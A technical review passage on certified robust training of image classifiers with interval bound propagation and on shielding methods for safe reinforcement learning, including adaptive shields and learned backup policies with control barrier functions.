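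*Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) reports an MNIST run in which a ramp 2.5 times faster stopped the original method from converging, and the intervals inside the network never settled down. Even a slow ramp may not be enough. In a CIFAR-10 run at 4/255 with the original slow ramp, the ordinary error soon fell to about 20%, but the verified error stayed at 100% for over 100 epochs. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) still counts the lack of a ramp among the main causes of instability in pure IBP training, along with deep networks and the lack of a cap on gradient size. However, when Kaulen and colleagues let an optimizer choose the ramp length for one leading method, longer ramps gave better results on CIFAR-10 and shorter ones on TinyImageNet.

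In *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) prove a result for networks with one hidden layer and two classes. If ε is small enough and the layer is wide enough, IBP training from random weights will, with high probability, reach a point where IBP certifies every training example. The proof doesn't cover any ε above that limit, however wide the layer. The limit is far below an ε like 8/255 for CIFAR-10, because one of its terms has d^2.5·n³ in the denominator, where d is the number of input values and n the number of training examples, and this product is about 7 × 10²². The result is consistent with the experience that small radii are easier to train, but it keeps ε fixed throughout training, so it doesn't prove that a ramp helps.

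### Only the final radius needs a certificate

The radii along the ramp only help the optimization, so researchers normally don't certify them, unlike the regions where Berkenkamp and colleagues collected data from their pendulum. Many newer methods don't compute a valid worst-case limit during training. SABR, from 2023, runs IBP on a small box around the worst change that an attack finds, instead of on the full range. MTL-IBP, from 2024, adds the IBP loss to the loss on attacked images, with a weight α that balances the two. The guarantee then comes entirely from checking the finished network. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) uses branch and bound for this check, with up to 600 seconds per image.

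For a trained network, a certificate at radius ε also covers every smaller radius around the same image, because the smaller cube lies inside the larger one. The certified range can also grow separately for each image without changing the weights. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) checks a network trained for 8/255 at 14 radii from 0 to 16/255 and records the largest radius that IBP-style bounds can certify for each image. This resembles Ledesma Martin and Pauli's rings, except that each larger cube has to be checked in full.

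Training a network for a larger radius can lower its certified accuracy at a smaller one. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained one network for a radius of 2/255 and another for 8/255. The first has a certified accuracy of 65.1% at 2/255. The second classifies only 53.7% of the test images correctly, so its certified accuracy can't exceed that at any radius. Training for the wider range therefore lowers certified accuracy at 2/255 by at least 11 percentage points. In contrast, when a region of states grows around a fixed controller, the old region stays certified.

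### Tighter bounds can train worse

IBP gives some of the loosest bounds available, so a natural improvement would be to train with tighter ones. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with several kinds of bounds and measured its certified accuracy at ε = 0.3. They scored tightness separately, by how much each method could certify on an ordinary network, with higher scores meaning tighter bounds.

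| Bounds used in training | Tightness score | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Jovanović and colleagues prove that a perfect optimizer would do at least as well with bounds that are strictly tighter in every case as with looser ones. The hBox bounds are strictly tighter than IBP's, yet training with them produced a worse network, so the worse result comes from the optimization.

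One cause is that the loss can jump. CROWN, for instance, uses one of two lines as the lower bound for a ReLU that could be active or inactive. The line is constant at zero when the unit's input ranges from −1.01 to 1, but equals the input when the range is −0.99 to 1, so its lowest point drops from 0 to −0.99. A tiny change in the weights can cause this switch, and the gradient just before it gives no information about the loss afterwards. Other tight bounds, such as DeepZ, give a continuous loss that depends on the weights in a complicated way, whereas IBP's loss is continuous and depends on them more simply.

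Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, add that IBP's bounds are loose on most networks but nearly exact on networks trained with IBP. They measure the ratio of the smallest possible output box to the one IBP computes. In the two-pixel example, this ratio is one half for the A score at small ε. Training with IBP raises the ratio almost to 1, while methods that don't use IBP barely change it.

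The paradox has exceptions. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, found that tighter bounds gave better results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and when they limited the total (Euclidean) size of the change instead of the change to each pixel. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) reduces the jumps by smoothing the loss, which improved training with tight bounds. But the methods with the best scores on ReLU networks still use IBP.

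### The price in ordinary accuracy

Making IBP exact restricts what a network can compute. In a network of two linear layers, all paths from a given input to a given output must change the output in the same direction. The two-pixel network did not meet this condition, since raising x₂ raised one unit and lowered the other. Mao and colleagues show that with d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, only 2d − 1 of such a network's d² overall signs can be chosen freely. For d = 10, that is 19 out of 100. They see this restriction as an explanation for the loss of accuracy.

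Certified training is usually compared with adversarial training, which trains on the most damaging changes an attack can find and offers no proof of robustness. Melis and colleagues trained networks of the same design both ways, and their certified networks also learned to imitate the outputs of the adversarially trained ones. "Under attack" is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly when attacked with AutoAttack, a strong set of attacks.

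| Images and ε | Adversarial training: ordinary accuracy | Under attack | Certified training: ordinary accuracy | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7% | 72.4% | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.6% | 42.0% | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8% | 33.2% | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

The certified networks are less accurate both under attack and on unchanged images. Adversarial training is the better choice for somebody who only wants to resist known attacks, while certified training makes sense when a proof is worth the lost accuracy. In 2023, De Bartolomeis and colleagues found larger gaps in accuracy on unchanged images, up to 25 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 35 on TinyImageNet, so newer methods have recovered part of the loss.

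Melis and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of about zero for the adversarially trained networks, but they tested only ten images on each. De Palma tested 500 images on similar networks and certified 1.2% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, none at 8/255, and 17.4% on TinyImageNet. A proof is therefore sometimes possible after adversarial training, at least at the smallest radius.

At 8/255, fewer than 1% of images survive the attacks but lack a proof, so even a perfect verifier would raise certified accuracy by less than one percentage point. Any large improvement would require a better network.

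### Current scores and a critique

The next table gives ordinary accuracy and then certified accuracy for three sets of results from 2026. For Kaulen and colleagues, it shows the highest certified accuracy in their comparison with earlier work. ImageNet64 is the 1,000-class ImageNet collection with images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

| Images and ε | De Palma | Melis and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
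|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | – | 98.9% / 94.0% | 98.5% / 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.6% / 64.4% | 79.2% / 65.1% | 79.9% / 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.2% / 35.1% | 53.7% / 35.8% | 51.0% / 35.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 43.9% / 27.6% | 40.1% / 28.2% | 39.8% / 30.7% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 28.6% / 14.1% | – | – |

Certified accuracy has improved more at a radius of 2/255 than at 8/255. At 2/255, plain IBP reached 52.9% in 2021, about 12 points below today's best. At 8/255, Gowal and colleagues reached 32.0% in 2018, and eight years of work on ReLU networks have added about four points. SortNet, which uses a different kind of unit, reaches 40.4% at 8/255.

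Kaulen and colleagues argue that the usual comparisons between methods are misleading. Every method has settings that trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy, but most papers report a single setting, often after tuning the new method more than its rivals. They gave four methods the same budget of 300 training runs per benchmark and compared each method's whole range of trade-offs. Older methods improved a great deal. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP, from 2020, rose from 67.6% ordinary and 57.1% certified accuracy to 76.3% and 60.9%. At 8/255 all four methods ended up close together, and plain IBP had the highest certified accuracy in their results, as it did on MNIST.

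Their second complaint is that researchers commonly choose settings by looking at the test images. They did so themselves to keep their results comparable, then repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. The scores fell at both radii. Training on fewer images may account for some of the drop, but choosing settings on the test set is bound to inflate a method's scores, including their own in the table.

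Results also vary by chance. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the same settings from different random starts, the standard deviation reached 0.5 percentage points, so they disregard smaller differences. Melis and colleagues report an average gain of only 0.37 points over the best earlier ReLU networks on the colour benchmarks. By the 0.5-point standard, most of the differences between the leading methods on CIFAR-10 are also too small to be meaningful.

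### Larger images and larger networks

Certified accuracy on ImageNet64 rose from 6.1% for the first certified network, by Gowal and colleagues, to 14.1% for De Palma's. But De Palma's network still misclassifies more than 70% of unchanged images. Adding layers is unlikely to fix this, because IBP's bounds on an untrained network loosen exponentially with depth. Mao and colleagues got better certified accuracy from wider networks but not from deeper ones.

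A different approach limits how fast the scores can change as the image changes. Suppose the gap between the top two scores is 0.6 and can't shrink by more than 2 for each unit of distance between images. Then no change smaller than 0.3 can alter the class. This gives a certified radius for each image after a single run of the network, without branch and bound. As *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains, most standard layers have such a limit, but attention layers do not. The difficulty is keeping the limit low enough for the radius to be useful.

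*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds this limit into networks with one to two billion parameters and certifies them on ImageNet. It improves certified accuracy over earlier networks of this kind by up to 8% at ε = 1. Here ε is the Euclidean size of the whole change to the image, so the result isn't comparable with the scores above. A change of size 1 could turn one colour value of one pixel from its minimum to its maximum or, if spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, move each value by less than one level out of 255.

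## Updating a shield as its model improves

An image classifier can be certified at the end of training because its mistakes until then do no damage, but a machine that learns by trial and error can have an accident in its first minute. A shield reduces this risk by checking every action before the machine carries it out. Engineers can attach a shield to almost any reinforcement learning algorithm, because it works only with states and actions. Here, the scope of the guarantee is the set of allowed actions, and how far it can grow depends on how much the engineers know about the environment.

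### A rule, a model and a game

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build a shield from a safety rule and a model that lists what the environment might do after each action. The model can be coarse and needs no probabilities. In one example, a learner controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and tries to save energy. An open valve lets in one to two litres per second, and up to one litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

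The shield comes from solving a game in which the learner sets the valve and the environment chooses the flows. A position is lost if the environment can force a violation from there. The algorithm finds all the lost positions, and the shield allows only actions that are sure to avoid them. For the tank, the game has 602 positions. The shield lets the learner open the valve at 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would bring the level to 99. At 94 litres the level could reach 100, so the shield blocks the action.

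A pre-shield gives the learner a list of allowed actions before it chooses. A post-shield replaces the learner's chosen action only if that action is unsafe. The post-shield also works with a finished policy that was trained without one. If a post-shield is used during training, it has to stay in place afterwards, because the learner may never have learned to avoid the actions that the shield replaced.

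Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields enforce the rule and block an action only if some environment that fits the model could make it lead to a violation. In one test, a simulated car with a shield never hit a wall, while a car without one was still crashing at the end of training.

If the environment behaves randomly, ruling out every possible accident may leave no allowed actions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes the usual solution. The paper's software computes the risk of each action, which is the probability of a violation if the system takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows every action whose risk is below a chosen limit. If no action is below the limit, it allows the actions with the lowest risk. The software builds the shield automatically, but the user must supply the model.

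### What a poor model does to a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach. In the tank example, the engineer might not know that the inflow never exceeds two litres per second. If she assumes a limit of five, the shield stops the learner from opening the valve above 84 litres, although opening it is safe up to 93. If she assumes a limit of one, the shield lets the learner open it at 96 litres, and the tank can overflow.

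The construction also counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the learner, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. In the tank example, the shield stops blocking anything once the water behaves in a way the model rules out.

A fixed shield keeps these errors however much data the learner collects. Several methods therefore rebuild the shield during training, and they differ in how they treat untried actions.

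### Finding the states that stay safe

Hashimoto and colleagues block such actions until the data support them. They look for a set of states such that, from every state in the set, some choice of actions keeps the system in the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε.

If the probabilities are known, a backward recursion finds this set. For a candidate set Ω, let p_j(x) be the best achievable probability of staying in Ω from step j to step N, starting from state x. At the last step, p_N(x) is 1 in Ω and 0 outside. For earlier steps,

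p_j(x) = the largest expected value of p_{j+1}(next state) over all actions, for x in Ω

and p_j(x) = 0 outside Ω. The algorithm keeps the states where p₀ is at least 1 − ε. Dropping the others makes Ω smaller, which may lower the probabilities of the states that remain, so it repeats the calculation until no more states drop out.

Suppose a robot stands in one of three cells, A, B and C, with a steep drop beyond C. It has only one action, which is to move away from the drop. From A this always leaves it in A. From B it reaches A with probability 0.92 and slips to C otherwise. From C it reaches B with probability 0.8 and falls otherwise. For N = 2, the values of p₀ are:

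| Candidate set | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1 | 0.984 | 0.80 |
| A and B | 1 | 0.92 | – |
| A | 1 | – | – |

With ε = 0.10, only C drops out, and the final set is A and B. With ε = 0.05, B passes the first round but fails the second, because a slip to C now counts as leaving the set. The final set is then just A.

When the probabilities are unknown, Hashimoto and colleagues assume that the environment is a linear MDP. This means that the probability of landing in any set of states is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that describe each state and action. The engineer supplies the features, but the weights are unknown. The algorithm estimates each expected value in the recursion by least squares and subtracts a margin βσ, where σ is large for states and actions with little data. With high probability, the results are therefore no higher than the true values, so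 any state that passes the test belongs in the set.

The set can grow as data arrive because this margin shrinks. In the simplest case, each pair of state and action has its own feature, and σ after n tries is 1/√(n + 1). If β = 1 and ε = 0.10, and we ignore the margins at A, then the margin at B is 0.05 after 400 tries, so B's score is 0.87 and it fails. B passes once the margin has shrunk to 0.02, after about 2,500 tries.

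For N = 1, the shield allows an action if its lowered probability of staying in the set is at least 1 − ε. For larger N, the list of allowed actions depends on the step. A learner that freely combines allowed actions may lose the N-step guarantee, because each action's value is calculated as if later choices will be good. Hashimoto and colleagues write their online algorithm for N = 1.

### Separate data for proposing and certifying

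The theorem behind the margins holds for a set chosen before anyone looks at the data, but the algorithm uses data to choose the set. If 100 doubtful cells each have a 5% chance of an accident per visit, and each is visited 20 times, about 36 will have no accidents by luck. An algorithm that keeps the accident-free cells will pick those 36, and the same data will then show no accidents in them. With 20 new visits to each, about 23 of the 36 would have at least one accident.

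Hashimoto and colleagues therefore keep two collections of data. The algorithm runs the recursion on the first, starting from all the states that satisfy the safety rule, and produces a tentative set of states. It then repeats the calculation once for this fixed set, using only the second collection, and accepts the set if every state passes. The new shield takes its allowed actions from this second calculation. If the linear model is correct, the check rejects any set that lacks the property, with a chosen confidence η.

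If the same data serve both purposes, the proof no longer applies without another argument. The paper acknowledges that what remains is a "practical data-driven shielding template motivated by the theory".

Independence also requires the certification data to come from fresh starts under a fixed policy that does not depend on the learner's progress or on the current shield. This is easy in a simulator but awkward on a real machine, where the current shield prevents accidents. The engineer could use the initial shield, which was fixed in advance, but then most of the data would come from the initial set and provide little information about the states that the larger set would add.

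An optional rule accepts a new set only if it contains the old one. Hashimoto and colleagues include it so that random noise doesn't shrink the shield. But under this rule, a bad state that gets in by mistake can never be removed. Later sets that correctly exclude it will be rejected, and the shield will stop growing. Without the rule, the allowed set can shrink, so mistakes can be corrected.

### The shield on a mountain car

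The shield was tested on a version of MountainCar, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. Two learning algorithms were each run 30 times. A run counted as fully safe if the car's position and speed stayed within set limits for all 4,000 training steps.

| Algorithm | Fully safe runs, without and with shield | Runs that reached the goal, without and with shield |
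|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9 and 30 | 23 and 28 |
| SARSA | 9 and 30 | 23 and 20 |

The improvement in safety is far too large to be due to chance, but the changes in how often the car reached the goal are small enough that chance could explain them. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that the shield held SARSA back by blocking some of the fast swings the car needs.

The result comes from testing and doesn't follow from the proof. Thirty safe runs out of thirty are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%. A one-step guarantee also weakens over a long run. Even with ε = 0.001, it ensures only about a 2% chance of staying in the set for 4,000 steps.

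The experiment also departs from the theory. It uses a tuned parameter in the margin, much as Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed their multiplier at 2. For continuous states, the theorem adds a correction for the gaps between grid points, equal to the number of features times their steepest rate of change times the grid spacing. Here that is about 108 × 120 × 0.01, or 130. It would still be far above 1 if the features were scaled down to the size the theorem requires. Since no probability exceeds 1, no state could pass with the full correction. Hashimoto and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and present the linear model as a compromise, without claiming that real machines follow it.

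### Starting with every action allowed

Hashimoto and colleagues' method needs an initial safe set. The shield in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) starts with no knowledge of the environment and allows every action until there is evidence against it.

Their algorithm records each training run as a sequence of actions and observations and arranges these sequences in a tree. It then merges points in the tree that seem to behave alike, which turns the tree into an automaton, a compact map of states and transitions. If an action caused a crash at one point, the shield also blocks it at every point merged with that one, even where the learner has never tried it. Merging too many points would block harmless actions, so the algorithm merges two points only if they share a long enough sequence of later events.

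Their results show how much the benefit depends on the task. Each figure is a mean over 30 runs.

| Task | Training episodes with a violation, without and with shield | Reward of the best controller, without and with shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot avoiding another robot on a grid | 6,996 and 5,623 | 0.37 and 0.07 |
| Car racing | 180 and about 41 | 376 and 622 |

On the grid, the shield prevented only a fifth of the violations, and the final controller was worse. Waga and colleagues think the merging also blocked useful exploration. Training there took about 76 minutes with the shield and three without it. In car racing, the shield prevented about 77% of the violations, and the reward rose by two thirds.

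A shield built from a complete enough automaton is provably safe. But the learner has to explore enough to produce such an automaton, so the guarantee holds only in the limit. The method also assumes that the environment responds in a fixed way once its own moves are known.

Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, drop that assumption by learning automata with probabilities. During training, they assume that an untried action leaves the situation as safe as it was, which allows exploration. For the final shield, they assume that an untried action leads to a violation, so the shield blocks it.

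Tappler and colleagues tested the method on 24 grid worlds with pits and slippery tiles. In the largest zigzag-shaped and walled grids, learners without a shield failed to reach the goal consistently even after 30,000 episodes. Shielded learners did better on average and fell into fewer pits. In a third type of grid, where the pits lay further from the best routes, the shield made almost no difference. They say they cannot enforce absolute safety, because the learner has to experience some violations before the shield can prevent others.

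### Loosening the shield when progress stalls

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) keep the model fixed during training and change how strict the shield is. The shield allows an action if δ times its risk is no more than the risk of the safest available action. If the safest action has a risk of 2% and δ is 0.5, the shield allows risks up to 4%. When the learner stops making progress, the method lowers δ. Lowering it to 0.4 raises the limit to 5%. The method restores the old value of δ once the learner makes progress again.

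They tried the method on Pac-Man, with a model of the ghosts learned beforehand in small mazes and a shield that looked ten steps ahead. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the average score over 300 training games from −360 to 535 and the share of wins from 4% to 84%. They don't report violations separately, but a game ends only when Pac-Man wins or a ghost catches it, so the ghosts must have caught it in about 16% of games with the shield and 96% without. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the shield raised the score from −129 to 340, but Pac-Man won no games with or without it. Pac-Man survived longer with the shield, but the ghosts eventually surrounded it, and ten steps of warning were too few to escape.

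The risk figures also hold only if the learner makes the safest choices afterwards. Jansen and colleagues point out that a series of bad choices can still make a violation very likely, even if the shield allows each one.

### Shields with adaptive probabilities

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume that the engineer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Their algorithm counts the transitions during training and computes an interval for each probability. Suppose an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the worst case, 30%, and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the best case, 10%, and allows it.

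Brorholt and colleagues' standard version is robust and rebuilds the shield every 1,000 episodes. At first the intervals are so wide that nearly every action looks too dangerous, so the shield allows only the actions closest to the safest one. The learner can get stuck at this stage because it can't collect the data that might show a blocked action to be safe. They therefore let the learner take a random action 5% of the time, even if the shield would block it. When they limited these random actions to the allowed ones, the learner tended to stop exploring once the shield had accepted a single route.

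In a task where the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, the final policies compared as follows:

| Shield | Unsafe episodes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 30.4 |
| Adaptive | 3.9% | 8.3 |
| Built from the true probabilities | 4.5% | 19.9 |

In most of the five tasks, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield built with perfect knowledge. However, the learner earned less than half as much reward with the adaptive shield.

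More frequent updates didn't always help. In an aircraft task, updating the shield every 250 episodes led to a final policy that was unsafe in 12.9% of episodes, compared with 7.0% when updating every 2,000. Robust shields can also hold the learner to a mediocre route in this task, because routes the learner frequently flies have narrow intervals and so look safer than untested routes, even if one of those would be better.

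How far the shield looks ahead mattered more in another task, where the learner chooses between two roads of 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the learner took the more rewarding road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, while with a lookahead of 100 steps no episodes were unsafe.

Updates can also disturb learning. Alshiekh and colleagues can show that learning still converges with a fixed shield because the shield and its environment together form one unchanging problem, but every update changes that problem. Brorholt and colleagues saw the reward drop for a while after an update in three of the five tasks.

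The next table compares how the allowed set changes in each method and what protects the learner in the meantime.

| Method | Changes to the allowed set | Guarantee during learning |
|---|---|---|
| Alshiekh and colleagues | None | The rule always holds, if the model covers everything the environment does |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | Only grows under the optional rule, otherwise can also shrink | Each check has confidence η, given fresh data and a correct linear model |
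| Waga and colleagues | Starts with every action, then can shrink or grow | None until the automaton is complete enough |
| Tappler and colleagues | Starts with every action, then can shrink or grow | None |
| Jansen and colleagues | Grows when progress stalls, then shrinks back | No limit on the total risk |
| Brorholt and colleagues | Can shrink or grow | None, since random actions bypass the shield |

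Only Hashimoto and colleagues give a proof for a shield rebuilt from data while the learner is still training, and it covers one check at a time.

### An error budget for repeated checks

A shield that grows in many stages needs many checks. Suppose each check has a 1% chance of accepting a bad set. If the algorithm proposes 100 bad sets and the checks are independent, the chance of accepting at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and a single error can be enough to cause an accident. The chance is lower if fewer of the proposed sets are bad, but nobody knows in advance which ones are good.

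The remedy is to set a total budget δ for the whole training run and give each check a share of it. Check number n may be wrong with probability at most

δ_n = 6δ/(π²n²).

The infinite sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so the shares of any finite number of checks add up to less than δ. The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances, so it is also less than δ. This is true even if the checks are not independent and each proposal depends on earlier results, as long as every check uses fresh data. Failed checks use up their share too, because each could have accepted a bad set.

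Later checks have to be more reliable, and that takes more data. Suppose that each check must estimate a failure rate to within one percentage point. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray from the true value, this takes ln(1/δ_n)/(2 × 0.01²) samples. For a total budget of 5%:

| Check | Allowed chance of error | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0% | 17,500 |
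| 10th | 0.030% | 40,500 |
| 100th | 0.00030% | 63,500 |
| 1,000th | 0.0000030% | 86,500 |

The hundredth check is 10,000 times as strict as the first but needs less than four times as much data. The first 100 checks take about 5.4 million samples in total, compared with 2.3 million if each has a 1% chance of error and there is no limit on the combined chance. An engineer who knew in advance that there would be exactly 100 checks could divide the allowed chance of error equally among them and use 3.8 million. On a real machine, collecting fresh data for every check is likely to be a greater burden than making the checks stricter, since none of these samples can help to propose the next set.

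Hashimoto and colleagues require a fresh batch for each check, or separate batches set aside in advance, and leave a sharper accounting of repeated updates to future work. In one version of their method, Brorholt and colleagues divide a 10% error budget among all the unknown probabilities, but give each update a new 10%. A run of 10,000 episodes has nine updates based on data, so the budgets add up to 90%. The real chance of error is probably much lower, because each update reuses the earlier counts and the errors overlap.

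Berkenkamp and colleagues' theoretical multiplier makes all the confidence intervals hold at once, after every measurement. A single budget therefore covers every certificate without being divided, and the same data can be used both to propose a region and to certify it. The multiplier also makes all the intervals wider.

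## Extending a small certified set with a learned backup policy

The shields in the previous section used models that were incomplete or learned from data. When engineers know the dynamics exactly, they can use simulation to decide whether a state is safe. They certify a small base set, in which a simple controller can keep the system forever, and choose a backup policy meant to bring the system there. A state counts as safe if, in simulation, the backup policy brings the system from that state to the base set within a time T without breaking a constraint. In PS2-RL, Yun and colleagues train a neural network as the backup policy, which enlarges the set of safe states.

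### Braking before a wall

*Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) explains the underlying method with a vehicle that must not pass a certain point. Suppose a car is driving towards a wall and can brake at up to 5 m/s². The base set contains every state in which the car is stopped in front of the wall, and the backup policy is to brake as hard as possible. From 20 m/s, the car needs 4 seconds and 40 metres to stop.

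| Horizon T | Highest speed that can count as safe | Distance to the wall needed at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 5 m/s | 2.5 m |
| 2 s | 10 m/s | 10 m |
| 4 s | 20 m/s | 40 m |

With T = 2 seconds, a car travelling at 15 m/s doesn't count as safe even if the wall is a kilometre away, because it can't stop within 2 seconds. A longer T adds such states to the safe set and never removes any. If the car reaches the base set after 2 seconds, the base controller keeps it there, so it is still there after 4 seconds.

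Now suppose the backup policy brakes at only half strength. With T = 4 seconds, the highest speed that can count as safe drops to 10 m/s, and the car needs 20 metres to stop from that speed. The set is smaller, but every state in it is still safe. A learned backup policy needs no certificate of its own because the simulation runs the actual network, so a state doesn't count as safe if the network fails to keep the car safe from there. A Lyapunov function, by contrast, has to pass a check over a whole region before anyone can rely on it. The drawback of simulation is that the engineer never gets an explicit description of the safe set and has to run a new simulation at every decision.

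### Choosing the closest safe action

The car doesn't have to follow the backup policy. It may do anything that keeps the backup policy available, and the method enforces this by limiting how fast the safety margin can shrink. Here the margin h is the distance that would remain between the car and the wall after a full stop. If the car has speed v and acceleration u, the margin shrinks at a rate of v(1 + u/5). The rule is that this rate may not exceed αh, where α is a constant that the engineer chooses. For α = 1 and a speed of 20 m/s:

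| Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|
| 40 m | 5 m/s² (no restriction) |
| 20 m | 0 |
| 10 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 0 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

If the task policy outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s² when the margin is 20 metres, the filter changes it to 0, the closest allowed value. Full braking satisfies the rule at any margin of zero or more, because it doesn't reduce the margin. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that the backup action is allowed everywhere in the safe set, so there is always at least one action the filter can choose.

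Most systems have no simple formula for h, so the filter applies the rule to the predicted margin at a series of times along the simulated path, and once to the base set at time T. Each application gives one inequality. If the dynamics are linear in the action, the inequalities are too, and finding the closest allowed action is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly.

A longer T means more inequalities. In Yun and colleagues' lane-keeping task, T is 1 second and the checks are 0.05 seconds apart, which gives 21 time points. The program has 89 inequalities, made up of four safety limits at each time point, one condition for the base set and four limits on the controls. Raising T to 3 seconds would increase the total to 249. The computer would also have to simulate further ahead and work out how a small change in the current state would affect each later point on the path.

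### Training the backup policy, then the task policy

Yun and colleagues start with a linear controller around a resting point and use a small ellipsoid around that point as the base set. The ellipsoid must satisfy the safety limits, the controller must stay within the motor limits, and the system must never leave the ellipsoid. They prove that a small enough ellipsoid always meets these conditions if a linear controller can stabilize the system there. For the ellipsoids they use, they report figures for the safety and motor limits, but they don't report a check that the full nonlinear system stays inside. In lane keeping, the ellipsoid extends only 0.21 metres to each side of the centre, so the linear approximation should be very good, but this is less clear for the quadrotor.

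The first phase trains the backup policy, which receives a reward of βᴺ if it reaches the base set safely in N steps and nothing if it breaks a constraint or never arrives. In lane keeping β is 0.92, so the reward is 0.66 for arriving in 5 steps and 0.19 for arriving in 20. A perfect policy would reach the base set as quickly as possible from every state where this can be done safely, and so would give the largest possible safe set for any T. Training only approximates such a policy. To make training easier, Yun and colleagues start the system close to the base set and widen the range of starting states whenever the policy succeeds in more than 90% of recent lane-keeping attempts. They certify nothing at these intermediate stages.

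The second phase freezes the backup policy and trains the task policy. The quadratic program becomes the last layer of the network, a projection layer that replaces each proposed action with the closest allowed one. The layer is differentiable, so training takes its corrections into account. Yun and colleagues prove that if the system starts in the safe set, the projected actions are safe for any task policy, even an untrained one. This guarantee depends only on the frozen backup policy, so updates to the task policy can't invalidate it. They also prove that the layer can still approximate any continuous policy that satisfies the inequalities. If the backup policy is poor, though, the best safe policy may not satisfy them.

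The first phase has no such protection, since the backup policy learns by failing in simulation. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) aims to train a neural backup policy without any violations, and adds a certified backup set for that policy to the existing ones. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) computes a larger backup set and a matching controller without a learned policy.

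### Lane keeping and a flying loop

In the lane-keeping task, a simulated car tracks a curve that swings 2.5 metres to each side, but must stay within 1.8 metres of the centre. The quadrotor has ten state variables and tracks a vertical loop with a full flip in about two seconds. The loop peaks at 3.5 metres, half a metre above a ceiling the quadrotor must not cross. In both tasks, the reward is the negative of a weighted tracking cost, but Yun and colleagues report the tracking errors instead of the reward.

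The paper compares PS2-RL with seven alternatives. Two use SAC, a standard learning algorithm, with a small or large penalty for violations. SAC-Lagrangian and CPO train toward a target of zero expected violations. CBF-RL filters actions with a barrier function chosen in advance. Like PS2-RL, model predictive shielding (MPS) simulates a learned recovery policy, but it switches to that policy abruptly instead of adjusting the action. The last alternative is PS2-RL with a hand-designed backup policy. Each method had ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes per run.

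| Method | Lane: sideways error | Lane: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error | Quadrotor: safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, small penalty | 0.53 m | 1.8% | 1.00 m | 47.3% |
| SAC, large penalty | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.52 m | 30.0% | 1.94 m | 58.6% |
| CPO | 2.51 m | 64.2% | 10.62 m | 70.0% |
| CBF-RL | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m | 100% |
| MPS | 0.68 m | 97.8% | 1.99 m | 100% |
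| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |

A car cannot safely reduce its lane-keeping error to zero, because the curve it is meant to follow leaves the lane. A car that followed the curve exactly inside the lane and otherwise drove along the lane's edge would have an error of about 0.35 metres. The learned backup policy cut the error above this minimum from 0.62 to 0.18 metres. The speed error rose from 0.43 to 0.80 m/s, but the reward gives speed error much less weight.

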